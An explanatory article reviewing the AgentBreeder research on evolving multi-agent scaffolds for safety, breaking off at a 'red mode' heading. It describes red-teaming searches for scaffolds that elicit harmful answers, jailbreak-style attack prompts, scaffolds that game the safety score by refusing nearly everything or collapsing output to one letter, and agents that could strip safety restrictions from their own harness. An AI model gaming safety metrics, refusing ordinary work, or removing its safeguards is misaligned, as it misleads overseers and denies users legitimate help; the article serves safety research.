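# AgentBreeder: evolving multi-agent scaffolds for safety and capability

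## What is AgentBreeder, and what problem does it address?

AgentBreeder is a method for designing scaffolds, the programs that coordinate several calls to a language model on one task. Developers usually write scaffolds by hand. AgentBreeder has a language model write them, scores each one for capability and safety, and creates new ones from the best. In *AgentBreeder*, J Rosser and Jakob Foerster (2025) of the University of Oxford make two main claims for the method. When the search rewards both capability and safety (the blue mode), they report that safety scores rise by an average of 79.4%, while capability holds steady or improves. This is a relative rise, so a score that went from 40 to 72 would count as a rise of 80%. When the search rewards capability together with unsafe answers (the red mode), they report that it produces scaffolds that are easy to attack but still competent at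 their task.

The language model that answers the questions stays the same throughout. Only the program around it changes.

### Scaffolds

A scaffold determines which calls to make to a language model, what prompt to send with each, and how to combine the outputs. In AgentBreeder, it is a piece of Python code. Researchers also use "agent", "framework" and "multi-agent system" for roughly the same thing. Here, "agent" refers only to a participant inside the scaffold, which in practice is the model plus a role and some instructions.

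A debate between two agents, with a third to give the final answer, can be as short as this sketch, where `ask` stands for one call to the model:

```python
def debate(question):
    first = ask("Solve this and explain how.", question)
    second = ask("Find the faults here, then do better.", question, first)
    reply = ask("Defend or correct your answer.", question, first, second)
    return ask("Weigh both sides. Give one answer.", question, second, reply)
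```

All four calls go to the same base model, which in AgentBreeder's experiments is OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The agents differ only in the text each call receives, and the user sees only the output of the last line. On an arithmetic problem, this arrangement helps if the second call catches an error in the first.

If the question asks for help with something dangerous that the model would refuse if a user asked directly, the first call in the debate may well refuse too. But the second call is told to find faults and do better, and it can easily treat a refusal as a faulty answer. If it complies, the last call must deliver one answer and has both a refusal and a full answer to choose from. The debate could also stop a harmful request that a single call would have answered. If a cleverly disguised request gets past the first call, the critic's instructions could lead the second call to flag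 the request's real purpose, so that the final answer is a refusal.

The scaffolds that AgentBreeder evolves can be much longer. Rosser and Foerster print one in full, the Optimized-Hierarchical-Expert-Panel. It has a moderator, experts in physics, biology and chemistry, a devil's advocate, a "synthesis expert" and a validator, and by a count from the code it makes eleven model calls per question. Each expert writes an analysis, the devil's advocate criticizes it, and the expert writes a revised answer. According to the framework's documentation, an agent's output reaches the others only if the program posts it to a shared transcript, and this program never posts the experts' revised answers or the synthesis. The validator, which supplies the final answer, therefore works from the experts' first analyses and the objections to them. Because the job titles are a poor guide to what such a system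 does, finding out how it will treat a harmful request requires running it or reading the code very closely.

### The seven seed scaffolds

AgentBreeder starts its search from the seven hand-designed scaffolds that Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) used in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. Chain-of-Thought prompts the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This takes a single call, so it is multi-agent only in a loose sense. Self-Consistency with Chain-of-Thought does the same several times in parallel and combines the answers. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own attempt and tries again. In LLM-Debate, several instances of a model argue towards an answer. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* that this beat single-model methods on six reasoning, factuality and question-answering tasks. Step-back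 Abstraction prompts the model for the principles behind a problem, then for the solution. Quality-Diversity collects deliberately varied answers and combines them, and Role Assignment has the model answer in different roles.

All seven scaffolds are designed to get more questions right, but they differ in safety. On prompts built to draw out harmful answers, Rosser and Foerster measured 18.0% safe answers for Role Assignment and 40.8% for Step-back Abstraction, each with a margin of error of five to six percentage points. Both used the same base model, so the difference comes from the scaffold.

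### The authors' motive

Rosser and Foerster argue that alignment research had almost exclusively studied single models in single-agent systems. Meanwhile, companies had begun to release agents that browse the web and carry out tasks for users, such as OpenAI's Operator and Convergence's Proxy. These agents would meet other agents and end up in untested arrangements. In their slides for the work, Rosser and Foerster hypothesise that new behaviours and new openings for attack can appear once a model is placed inside a multi-agent scaffold. They wanted to search possible scaffolds before deployment for designs that strengthen safety and designs that undermine it.

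Most of the earlier work on multi-agent safety that Rosser and Foerster cite either examines what happens when somebody plants a malicious or error-prone agent in a system, or builds one safety-minded system for a particular use, such as conversations with patients. AgentBreeder instead varies the design of the system itself. This suits a common case, in which a developer adds a scaffold to improve performance and doesn't intend to change how the model handles dangerous requests.

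The experiments cover a narrower setting than the one that motivates the work. Agents deployed on the web use tools, read pages written by strangers and interact with agents built on other models. AgentBreeder's scaffolds answer benchmark questions, and every agent in them runs on the same base model. Rosser and Foerster leave tools, outside information sources and mixed models to future work.

The testing gap described in the AgentBreeder paper persists. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, finds that safety benchmarks usually test models without the scaffolds that real deployments add, and cites AgentBreeder's blue-mode result as a sign that scaffold design itself matters for safety.

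### Automated Design of Agentic Systems

AgentBreeder builds directly on Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), which supplied its seed scaffolds. ADAS treats scaffold design as an optimisation problem with three parts: a search space (the scaffolds that the method can express), a search algorithm, and an evaluation function that scores each candidate. Several earlier methods searched fairly small spaces. PromptBreeder, for instance, varied only the wording of prompts. In ADAS, Hu and colleagues let a language model, the Meta Agent, write the scaffold as a Python program. Python can express any computation, so in theory the search can reach any scaffold.

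Their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, starts with an archive of hand-designed scaffolds and their scores. In each round, the Meta Agent uses the archive to come up with an idea for a new scaffold, describes it, and implements it as a single function. A framework of under 100 lines handles tasks such as formatting prompts. The Meta Agent then reviews its work twice to check that the design is new and the code has no obvious mistakes. The program runs on a set of validation questions, and if it crashes, the Meta Agent receives the error message and can try up to five times to fix it. The algorithm adds the scaffold and its score to the archive, and the next round starts from the larger archive. The published experiments ran for 25 or 30 rounds.

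Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the Meta Agent and the cheaper GPT-3.5 inside the scaffolds. On DROP, a reading test, their best scaffold scored 79.4 out of 100, against 65.8 for the best hand-designed one (the match with AgentBreeder's 79.4% is a coincidence). On a multilingual mathematics test, it scored 53.4% against 39.0%. The gains were much smaller on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (69.6% against 65.9%), and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science (34.6% against 31.6%), with overlapping confidence intervals on both. Hu and colleagues suspected that the model lacked the knowledge those questions need, which rearranging its calls cannot supply. AgentBreeder keeps DROP, MMLU and GPQA as its capability tests and drops the mathematics one, so there was not much reason to expect a better scaffold to produce large gains on two of its three tests, MMLU and GPQA.

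Meta Agent Search scores scaffolds only on performance. Hu and colleagues listed safety among the things an evaluation function could measure, and they named search over several objectives as future work. Their own safety precautions were to run the generated code in isolated containers and inspect it by hand. This protects the researchers' computers, but it does not show whether a scaffold that answers more questions correctly will also answer a larger number of dangerous questions.

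In their slides, Rosser and Foerster describe AgentBreeder as ADAS plus quality-diversity plus multiple objectives. The added objective is safety. In the blue and red modes, AgentBreeder scores each new scaffold on both capability and safety. Blue mode searches for designs that do well on both, while red mode searches for capable designs that give unsafe answers. A third mode ignores safety and serves as a comparison.

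Quality-diversity is a family of search methods that look for many good solutions of different kinds. (The seed scaffold of the same name applies a similar idea to the answers to a single question.) Meta Agent Search relied on its prompt for variety, asking the Meta Agent for "interestingly new" designs. AgentBreeder builds variety into selection by grouping scaffolds with similar names and code and breeding from the best of each group, so an unusual design can survive without being the best overall. Rosser and Foerster also want variety for safety, because a wide range of scaffolds should expose more of the base model's weaknesses than many versions of one design.

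### The five tests

Three of AgentBreeder's five tests measure capability. DROP has questions about English paragraphs. Some require only looking up a fact, while others require counting, adding or sorting. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects across the sciences, the humanities and other fields. GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts in the field score 65% and non-experts 34%. Rosser and Foerster's abstract also mentions mathematics benchmarks, but none of the five tests is dedicated to mathematics.

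AgentBreeder measures safety with the "attack-enhanced" part of SALAD-Bench, a set of harmful requests with added text that makes a refusal less likely. People wrote some of the attacks, other language models produced some, and automatic optimisation produced the rest. A judge model rates each answer safe or unsafe, and the safety score is the percentage rated safe.

The prompts were designed to be hard. In *SALAD-Bench*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) began with about 21,000 questions in 66 categories of harm and discarded those that language models commonly refused. They applied a range of attack methods to the remaining 4,000 or so, producing about 240,000 variants, and tested every variant on a panel of models. The final set is the 5,000 that drew the highest share of unsafe answers, so scores on it don't estimate how often a model gives unsafe answers in ordinary use. Li and colleagues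 built a harder test partly because, by their account, modern models handled traditional harmful questions safely about 99% of the time.

The panel cannot have included AgentBreeder's base model, because SALAD-Bench appeared in February 2024 and that version of GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024. Rosser and Foerster therefore slightly overstate the evidence when their slides describe these prompts as proven to elicit harmful answers from the base model. The low scores of the seed scaffolds do suggest that the attacks work on it too.

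The fifth test, TruthfulQA, contains questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and finance. Rosser and Foerster use the test to measure helpfulness. A scaffold that refused every question would be useless but get an excellent safety score, and it would score poorly on TruthfulQA.

### Publication history

Rosser and Foerster released the first version of the AgentBreeder paper in February 2025, with a title about mitigating "the AI Safety Impact of Multi-Agent Scaffolds". They gave a talk under that title at a workshop on self-improving models at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The page header of version 3 wrongly suggests that the paper appeared at the main ICLR conference. Rosser and Foerster published it at the main NeurIPS conference later in 2025, changing "Safety Impact" in the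 title to "Safety Risks". The two main claims in the abstract stayed the same.

Version 4, from October 2025, is the NeurIPS text and has the same benchmark score tables as version 3. It adds hypervolume, a single number for how much of the range of capability and safety scores a set of scaffolds covers. It also adds an explicit rule for choosing the "best" scaffold of a run. Rosser and Foerster take the scaffold with the highest sum of capability and safety, excluding any that engaged in reward hacking. A scaffold does this when it scores well on safety without being safe in any useful sense, for instance by refusing nearly everything.

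## How does AgentBreeder search for new scaffolds?

AgentBreeder's search works on a growing population of scaffolds, which starts as the seven seeds. In Rosser and Foerster's experiments, the Meta Agent that writes the new ones is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One generation goes as follows:

1. Run each new scaffold on a set of questions and record its scores.
2. Convert each scaffold's name and code into an embedding, a list of 12 numbers that comes out similar for similar texts.
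3. Sort the whole population, old and new, into clusters of similar scaffolds.
4. Within each cluster, find the scaffolds with the best combinations of scores.
5. Sample parents from these, either one to modify (mutation) or two to combine (crossover). Mutation gets twice the weight of crossover.
6. Have the Meta Agent write the new scaffold, revise it twice, and debug it if it crashes.

### Scoring a scaffold

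Each run uses a single capability test: DROP, MMLU or GPQA. Rosser and Foerster had a chain-of-thought agent attempt questions from the test, then built a validation set for the search from equal numbers of questions it had got right and wrong. On MMLU, this gives the search more questions on which a better design could make a difference. Seed scaffolds get about 80% of MMLU right, so a random sample would consist mostly of questions that nearly any scaffold can answer. Because of the balancing, scores during the search aren't comparable with scores on the ordinary test. The balanced set is harder than MMLU as a whole and easier than GPQA, where seed scaffolds score below 40% in the capability-only results.

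To measure safety, AgentBreeder has each scaffold answer 100 of SALAD-Bench's attack-enhanced prompts. A judge model checks the answers against yes/no questions drawn from an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution, a set of written principles for its Claude models. AgentBreeder uses these principles only to mark answers, whereas *Constitutional AI* (2022) used a short list of principles to train a less harmful assistant without human labels for harm. When Anthropic replaced the constitution in January 2026, it described the old one as a list of standalone principles. Such a list is easy to convert into yes/no questions. The new constitution would be harder to convert because it mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants.

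*Constitutional AI* also aims for an assistant that explains its objections instead of dodging the question. AgentBreeder's safety score gives a flat refusal as much credit as a thoughtful one.

A hundred prompts is a small sample. By a standard calculation, a scaffold that gives safe answers 30% of the time in the long run will usually score between 21% and 39%. Scaffolds are scored only when they are new, so a lucky score can keep one among the parents for many generations. The final results are more reliable because they come from questions not used in the search, with 250 per test in red mode and 500 in capability-only mode.

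### Choosing the parents

AgentBreeder groups scaffolds by agglomerative clustering. Every scaffold starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm merges the closest clusters until no two are within a distance of 0.7 of each other. This method doesn't require choosing the number of clusters in advance.

Within each cluster, AgentBreeder takes the Pareto front. One scaffold dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The front consists of the scaffolds that no other dominates. Four of the seeds can serve as an example, using their scores from the blue-mode results:

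| Seed scaffold | DROP | Safety score | Harm score (calculated as 100 minus safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-Diversity | 78.0 | 25.8 | 74.2 |
| Step-back Abstraction | 71.4 | 40.8 | 59.2 |
| LLM-Debate | 69.9 | 36.4 | 63.6 |
| Role Assignment | 75.8 | 18.0 | 82.0 |

Suppose Step-back Abstraction, LLM-Debate, Quality-Diversity and Role Assignment are all in one cluster. In blue mode, Step-back Abstraction beats LLM-Debate on both DROP and safety, and Quality-Diversity beats Role Assignment on both, so LLM-Debate and Role Assignment drop out. Quality-Diversity is 6.6 points ahead of Step-back Abstraction on DROP but 15 points behind on safety. Neither dominates the other, so both become possible parents.

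Red mode replaces the safety score with the harm score. Role Assignment, the least safe of the four, now comes top on the second objective and joins the front. Quality-Diversity stays there because nothing beats it on DROP. Step-back Abstraction, the safest, loses to both of them on both scores, and so does LLM-Debate. (The red-mode experiment measured the seeds afresh and got different figures, so this illustrates the rule and doesn't reconstruct the run.)

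With a Pareto front, the researchers don't have to decide how many points on DROP a point of safety is worth. But the front also helps extreme designs survive. If a scaffold refused everything, only a scaffold at least as safe could dominate it, no matter how badly it did on DROP. The scaffold that refused everything would probably stay on the front and could pass its refusals on to its offspring.

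A scaffold competes only with others in its cluster, and it remains a possible parent unless one of them dominates it. LLM-Debate, for example, doesn't compete with Step-back Abstraction if the two fall in different clusters. AgentBreeder takes this idea from an algorithm called MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain it with the example of designing a fast robot. The user chooses a few features, such as height and weight, and divides each into intervals to make a grid. Each cell holds the fastest robot found so far in its range of heights and weights, so a robot competes only with others of similar height and weight. The algorithm picks a cell at random, makes a modified copy of its robot, and measures the copy. The copy goes into the cell that matches its own height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot.

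One reason for keeping slower robots is that they can lead to faster ones. Many search methods assume that changing good solutions produces better ones, and they get stuck when the route to the best design passes through worse ones. Mouret and Clune argue that a search spread over many cells is less likely to get stuck, partly because a design from one cell can be a good starting point for another. Hu and colleagues saw something similar when they ran Meta Agent Search on visual logic puzzles. The best scaffold had an elaborate feedback mechanism that combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, though none of these ideas had performed especially well when they first appeared.

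With two objectives there is no single best scaffold, so AgentBreeder keeps a Pareto front in each cluster. Janmohamed and Cully (2025), in *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces*, trace this approach to Multi-Objective MAP-Elites, an algorithm that stores a front in every cell of the grid.

AgentBreeder also differs from MAP-Elites in how it distinguishes designs. It clusters scaffolds by an embedding of their program text, rather than by properties of the design itself, such as a robot's height and weight. Two scaffolds that handle every question almost identically can end up in separate clusters because the Meta Agent gave them different names and worded their prompts differently. A one-line change that makes a safe scaffold unsafe might not move it to another cluster. The clusters therefore guarantee variety in how scaffolds are written, but only indirectly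 promote variety in how they respond to harmful requests, which is the variety that matters for finding a model's weaknesses.

The distance threshold also affects how hard it is for a scaffold to become a parent. Janmohamed and Cully describe the trade-off for a related method, in which a new solution must outperform any existing one within a set distance. If the distance is too large, the method rejects most new solutions, and if it is too small, poor solutions get in without competition. In AgentBreeder, a very low threshold would put almost every scaffold in its own cluster, where it would automatically qualify as a parent. A very high threshold would put all scaffolds in one cluster, so unusual designs would have to compete with all the others.

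### Writing the offspring

The Meta Agent uses modified versions of the prompts that Hu and colleagues wrote for ADAS. The modified prompts include the framework's code, the archive of earlier scaffolds, and examples of correct and incorrect programs. For a mutation, it also receives the parent scaffold's name, rationale and code, plus one instruction sampled at random from a fixed list.

Rosser and Foerster list 18 instructions for capability and seven for safety. Most of the capability instructions change who takes part in a discussion or how it runs. One of the odder ones is "Simulate natural ecosystems by introducing predator-prey dynamics." One safety instruction describes a fail-safe that "returns a default output if unethical behavior or harmful patterns are detected". For a crossover, the Meta Agent receives two parents to "crossover/combine into a novel new system".

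The two lists may overlap in their effects. One safety prompt has agents check each other's answers for accuracy as well as ethics, which could also improve capability. The fail-safe, however, could raise the safety score just by returning its default output too often.

After writing a draft, the Meta Agent reviews it twice. In the first review, it considers whether the design is new enough, looks for mistakes and unnecessary steps, and checks that the answer will be in the right format. In the second, it corrects the code again using the incorrect examples. If the program crashes during evaluation, the Meta Agent sees the error message and has up to three rounds to fix it, compared with five in ADAS.

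The Optimized-Hierarchical-Expert-Panel, described earlier, is one scaffold this process produced. Its experts in physics, biology and chemistry match the three subjects of GPQA, which suggests that it evolved on that test. The capability prompts mention moderators, sceptics, panel discussions, hierarchies and expertise in a specific domain, and the scaffold has some version of each. It also ends with a validator, which matches the advice given with every mutation that a final agent to fix the format may be worthwhile, because answers in the wrong format score very badly. None of its agents has instructions about harmful requests.

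The scaffold also wastes a good deal of work. Because the experts' revised answers and the synthesis never reach the validator, four of the eleven model calls cannot affect the final answer, by a count from the code. The review prompt includes a check for unnecessary steps, but these calls survived it. Selection gave no reason to remove them either, since AgentBreeder doesn't score scaffolds on cost. (The same review prompt bans words like "new" and "improved" from scaffold names. "Optimized" evidently got through.)

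### The three modes

Rosser and Foerster's slides describe the blue mode as defence, the red mode as attack and the capability-only mode as a baseline. The same algorithm runs in all three, with these differences:

| Mode | Selection rewards | Mutation prompts | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Capability and safety | Capability and safety | 20 generations on each of DROP, MMLU and GPQA | About $600 |
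| Red | Capability and harm | Capability | 10 generations on DROP | About $115 |
| Capability-only | Capability | Capability | 20 generations on each of DROP, MMLU and GPQA | About $400 |

A blue run adds ten scaffolds per generation and ends with 207, including the seeds. Across the three tests, the 600 new scaffolds cost about $600, or roughly a dollar each, including the final evaluations. About $500 went on GPT-4o mini and $100 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude writes each scaffold in a handful of calls, but testing it can take several GPT-4o mini calls per question. These are small searches, and Rosser and Foerster say cost limited the number of generations and the population size.

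Blue mode encourages safety through both selection and its mutation prompts. If all 25 prompts were equally likely, 28% of its mutations would carry a safety instruction. One such instruction is to add an oversight agent that ensures "alignment with the constitution", apparently the same document the judge's questions came from. Any safety gain in blue mode could come from breeding the safer scaffolds, from telling Claude to add safeguards, or from both. Comparing blue mode with the capability-only mode can't separate these explanations, because the capability-only mode has neither the safety objective nor the safety prompts. A blue run without the safety prompts would have helped to separate them.

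In red mode, the Meta Agent writes scaffolds using the capability prompts, with no instruction to look for unsafe designs. The pressure towards unsafe designs comes from selecting parents that combine good DROP scores with unsafe answers. Rosser and Foerster intend this to represent a designer who works towards a faulty objective and unknowingly exposes a model's weaknesses. But red mode rewards unsafe answers directly, which few developers would do by accident. The capability-only mode is closer to the situation of a developer who adds a scaffold for performance without considering safety.

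The capability-only mode has only one objective, so the Pareto front of each cluster is its top-scoring scaffold, or several scaffolds if they tie for the highest score.

### What "self-improvement" means here

Only the scaffolds' code changes during a run, although the title of Rosser and Foerster's slides ends with "via self-improvement". The weights of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stay the same, and so does the procedure Claude uses to write new scaffolds. Claude has better examples to work from as the population improves, but it doesn't otherwise become a better designer.

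Other systems come closer to improving themselves. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), the agent produced in one round becomes the meta-agent for the next, although the model's weights again stay fixed. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own harness (another word for scaffold). Such an agent might remove safety restrictions written into the harness, or get the test answers without doing the task, so the researchers put their safeguards in parts of the system that the agent cannot edit. The scaffolds that AgentBreeder evolves only answer questions and never write their successors.

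## Did searching for safety make the scaffolds safer, and at what cost?

Blue mode found much safer scaffolds in two of its three runs, the ones on DROP and MMLU. However, the scaffold from the DROP run was worse at DROP than most of the seeds, and the one from the MMLU run was worse at answering ordinary questions. The scaffold from the GPQA run shows no such loss, but its safety gain was small enough to be due to chance.

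Rosser and Foerster picked one scaffold as the best of each run and tested it on 250 questions per benchmark that the search had not used. The results, with 95% intervals, were:

| Run | Capability | Range of the seeds on the same capability test | Safety score | Helpfulness (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 62.0 ± 4.8 | 61.4 to 78.0 | 86.0 ± 4.0 | 83.6 ± 4.4 |
| MMLU | 84.0 ± 4.4 | 77.6 to 81.6 | 84.4 ± 4.0 | 76.0 ± 5.2 |
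| GPQA | 36.8 ± 5.2 | 28.4 to 32.4 | 49.2 ± 6.8 | 86.8 ± 4.0 |

The seeds scored between 18.0 and 40.8 on safety and between 85.2 and 87.2 on helpfulness.

### Where the 79.4% comes from

Rosser and Foerster don't show how they calculated the average rise of 79.4%, but their results are enough to reconstruct it. The baseline is the safest seed, Step-back Abstraction, which scored 40.8 for safety. The DROP scaffold's safety score is 110.8% higher than that, the MMLU scaffold's 106.9% higher, and the GPQA scaffold's 20.6% higher, which gives a mean of 79.4%.

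The gains are 45.2, 43.6 and 8.4 percentage points. The first two are large. Step-back Abstraction gave unsafe answers to 59.2% of the attack prompts. The DROP scaffold did so for 14.0%, so about one attack in seven still worked. The GPQA scaffold gave unsafe answers to about half.

The choice of baseline is a strict one. Measured against the average seed, which scored 28.4, the mean rise would be about 157%. (Other tables in the paper give the seeds quite different safety scores, so any such percentage depends on which measurement of the seeds it uses.)

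Two of the three runs roughly doubled the safety score, while the third, on GPQA, raised it by a fifth, so the average gain of 79.4% isn't typical of any run. The GPQA gain may be due to chance, since that scaffold's lead over Step-back Abstraction is 8.4 points, with a margin of error of 8.8 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples.

### Was capability maintained?

The DROP result contradicts Rosser and Foerster's claim that capability held steady or improved. The scaffold's 62.0 is below six of the seven seeds and 16 points below the best of them, Quality-Diversity. It is also 9.4 points below Step-back Abstraction, the seed used as the safety baseline, and the two intervals don't overlap. A developer who replaced Step-back Abstraction with this scaffold would get far fewer unsafe answers but noticeably worse reading comprehension. The claim holds only against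 the weaker seeds, such as Chain-of-Thought, whose score of 66.6 is within the margin of error.

The same run did produce a scaffold that fits the claim. It scored 79.0 on DROP, 46.4 on safety and 88.0 on helpfulness. It is about as good as Quality-Diversity at DROP and 20.6 points safer, a difference well outside the margins of error. This is useful to anyone who wants the best DROP score available. However, it is only 5.6 points, or about 14%, safer than the safest seed.

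Rosser and Foerster preferred the other scaffold because its capability and safety scores have the higher sum, 148.0 against 125.4. Unlike the Pareto front, the sum treats a point on DROP and a point of safety as equally valuable, so gaining almost 40 points on safety outweighs losing 17 on DROP. Many developers would accept that loss of capability.

On MMLU and GPQA, the chosen scaffolds scored 2.4 and 4.4 points above the best seed. Capability held steady on both tests, but the intervals overlap, so it may not have improved.

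Rosser and Foerster also report a capability gain of up to 21.0% on GPQA. This figure compares a score of 39.2 with the best seed's 32.4, and those intervals overlap too. More importantly, the scaffold that scored 39.2 is not the one behind the GPQA safety figure. It scored 52.0 on safety but only 57.6 on helpfulness, almost 30 points below the seeds. The scaffold that counts towards the 79.4% improved on the best seed by 13.6%.

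By the stated rule, Rosser and Foerster should arguably have chosen the scaffold that scored 39.2. Its capability and safety scores on the test questions add up to 91.2, against 86.0 for the one they chose. They may have excluded it for reward hacking, which its helpfulness score would justify, or they may have chosen using scores from the search. If they excluded it for reward hacking, their best example of a capability gain comes from a scaffold they had ruled out.

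### Safety through refusal

The safest scaffold came from the GPQA run. It scored 95.2 on safety but 49.6 on helpfulness, 43% lower than the seeds. Rosser and Foerster explain that some scaffolds were safe in a trivial way, such as by replying "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to any question outside their domain.

This scaffold scored 31.2 on GPQA, the same as the Chain-of-Thought seed, so its capability score did not reveal the problem. Every capability question in a run has much the same form. In this run they were all multiple-choice science questions, which look nothing like the attack prompts. A scaffold can therefore do well on both objectives by answering science questions and refusing everything else, without working out whether a request is harmful.

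A scaffold could also appear safe through an even simpler trick, in which its final formatting agent reduces every output to a single letter. It would then answer a request for bomb-making instructions with a letter such as "C", and a judge would have little reason to call that unsafe.

Rosser and Foerster deserve credit for catching the problem and leaving this scaffold out of their headline figure. If they had counted it, safety would have risen by 133% in the GPQA run and by an average of about 117% across the three runs, by calculation.

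AgentBreeder did not identify the scaffolds that refused too much until after the search. Helpfulness was not one of the scores used to choose parents, so these scaffolds could produce offspring for 20 generations. This may be one reason the GPQA run ended with so little to show, since some of its 200 new scaffolds may have been variations on a design that would be ruled out for refusing too much.

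Rosser and Foerster also don't give a helpfulness score below which a scaffold counts as a reward hacker. They kept the scaffold from the MMLU run, which scored 76.0 for helpfulness. That is 9.2 points below Step-back Abstraction, and the calculated margin of error on the difference is about 6.8, so the loss is probably real. The scaffold could be a milder case of reward hacking. Its rise of 106.9% counts towards the average, so the headline figure depends a good deal on where the cutoff is set. Blanket refusal is an unlikely explanation for the DROP scaffold's safety score, because its helpfulness of 83.6 is within the margin of error of every seed.

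TruthfulQA is an indirect test of needless refusal. A scaffold loses points for repeating a misconception as well as for refusing to answer. The test also wasn't designed around harmless requests that sound dangerous, which an overcautious system is most likely to refuse. A scaffold could do well on TruthfulQA and still refuse to say which cleaning products should never be mixed, even though somebody who asks that is probably trying to stay safe. A more direct test would give each scaffold a few hundred such requests and count the refusals.

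### One run per benchmark

Rosser and Foerster ran blue mode once on each benchmark. Their intervals reflect the limited number of test questions, but not how much the results could vary if the search were repeated. In another run, Claude could have written different scaffolds and the sampling could have picked different parents. With one run per benchmark, we can't tell whether GPQA is a hard setting for blue mode or that run was unlucky. Repeating all three runs would have cost about another $600.

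Rosser and Foerster also summarize blue mode with hypervolume, which here is the area covered by the combinations of capability and safety that at least one scaffold in a set matches or beats, measured from a fixed reference point. They report that the discovered scaffolds cover 12% to 13% more area than the seeds on each benchmark. The published scores do not reproduce the reported hypervolumes if the reference point is zero on both scales. By that calculation, two of the DROP scaffolds alone would cover 0.61, but the reported figure for the discovered scaffolds is 0.44.

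### How later searches protect usefulness

Several papers from 2026 also search for safer agents, and their methods include safeguards to keep the agents useful. In most of their tests, unlike AgentBreeder's, the agents use tools such as email, file systems or booking services, and the attacks are mainly prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the agent reads. A low rate of successful attacks on such a test isn't comparable with a high score on SALAD-Bench, but the safeguards for usefulness would work for either task.

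One option is to limit how much task performance or safety the final choice can lose. *MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent's program fixed and searches for a better set of short working instructions for each request. The agent makes seven attempts, and an evaluator scores each for task performance, quality of the steps taken, and safety risk. The method then discards any attempt that did worse than the first on task performance or safety. If no later attempt remains, it keeps the first.

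Jiang and colleagues' results on a travel-planning benchmark show why the limit matters. With Gemma-4-31B-it, picking the safest attempt every time cut the average risk score from 0.304 to 0.063, but task performance fell from 0.748 to 0.650. Under the rule, risk fell only to 0.208, but task performance rose to 0.844. Part of this improvement is guaranteed, because the rule selects attempts using the same scores that they report, so the selected attempt can never score worse than the first on either measure. The method also uses about seven times as many tokens as a single attempt.

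A rule of this kind would have changed AgentBreeder's headline result. With Step-back Abstraction as the reference, it would exclude the DROP scaffold that scored 62.0 and select the one that scored 79.0 instead. The average rise in safety would then work out to about 47%. If the rule also protected helpfulness, neither of the two MMLU scaffolds with published scores would qualify.

*Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies its limit earlier, during the search. Like AgentBreeder, its method evolves whole programs and chooses parents from a Pareto front, but a program can become a parent only if it keeps at least 80% of the original program's successes on every measure of usefulness. Programs that fall short stay in the archive, where the language models that diagnose and write new candidates can learn from them. AgentBreeder's 95.2 scaffold kept less than 60% of the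 seeds' helpfulness, so a similar rule would have stopped it from becoming a parent if the search had measured helpfulness.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, the same base model as AgentBreeder, for their main experiment. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tool tasks, the success rate of injection attacks fell from 50.4% to 3.0%. The agent completed 28 of 60 ordinary tasks, up from 27. They also tested CaMeL, a hand-designed defence that restricts what untrusted data can make an agent do. In their setup, CaMeL stopped all 560 attacks, but the agent completed none of the 60 tasks.

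The 80% limit still allows some loss. On Agent-SafetyBench, which covers a wider range of unsafe behaviour and was run with a different base model, attack success fell from 82.6% to 62.0%, while helpfulness dropped from 54.8% to 48.3%. This smaller safety gain and the drop in helpfulness suggest that the AgentDyn result alone gives too favourable a picture. Wang and colleagues also scored candidates during the search on the same benchmark tasks they used for their final figures, so it is unclear how much the winning program's results depend on those particular attacks.

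Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on that second problem in *EvoSafeHarness*. They ran a separate search for each of fifteen combinations of a model and a field of work, such as finance or telecoms. Each search could use only its own training tasks, and the final scores came from 100 tasks withheld from it. They scored ordinary tasks, harmful user requests and injected instructions separately, so a program that blocked everything would fail the ordinary tasks.

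On average, the success rate of harmful user requests fell from 50.9% to 12.6%, and that of injected instructions from 40.4% to 7.4%. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 83.1% to 79.8%. As with AgentBreeder, the search was run only once in each setting, and Li and colleagues note that their intervals don't account for the randomness of the search. Fifteen searches are still better evidence than three, and the fall in successful attacks was statistically significant in thirteen of them. In the other two, the unprotected model already resisted nearly every attack.

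AgentBreeder tests its final scaffolds on unused questions too. This did not expose the scaffold that refused so much, because refusing works just as well on new attack prompts as on old ones. Unused questions can expose a program that has learned the details of its training tasks, which Li and colleagues found happens easily. Their method includes an independent reviewer, a language model that reads each new program without seeing the training tasks and sends back rules that a trivial change would defeat. When they removed the reviewer in three of the settings, the winning programs scored as well or better during the search but 19.5 points lower on the sealed tasks. One of them protected personal data only when the agent used two tools with particular names, so a tool that did the same job under another name would have bypassed the protection.

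Of these tests, the harmful user requests in this experiment are the closest to what AgentBreeder measures. A request to move money illegally looks much like a legal one, so a program can't tell harmful requests from ordinary tasks by their form, as AgentBreeder's GPQA scaffold could. But most of the defence's protection comes from checking actions, such as whether a trade matches what the user asked for. The defence worked much less well when the harm was in the text. For scam messages to a client, 9 of 15 attacks succeeded both with and without it. In AgentBreeder's safety test, the harm is always in the text because the scaffolds take no actions.

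## Do the other experiments show that scaffolds make a model less safe?

The other experiments show that a scaffold can make a model much safer or much less safe, but not that scaffolds usually make it less safe. Red mode, which rewards unsafe answers, produced results only slightly less safe than the least safe hand-designed seed. When searches rewarded capability alone, most of the resulting scaffolds were safer than comparable seeds. A much larger study from 2026 found that two common kinds of scaffold made almost no difference to safety on average.

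### What red mode found

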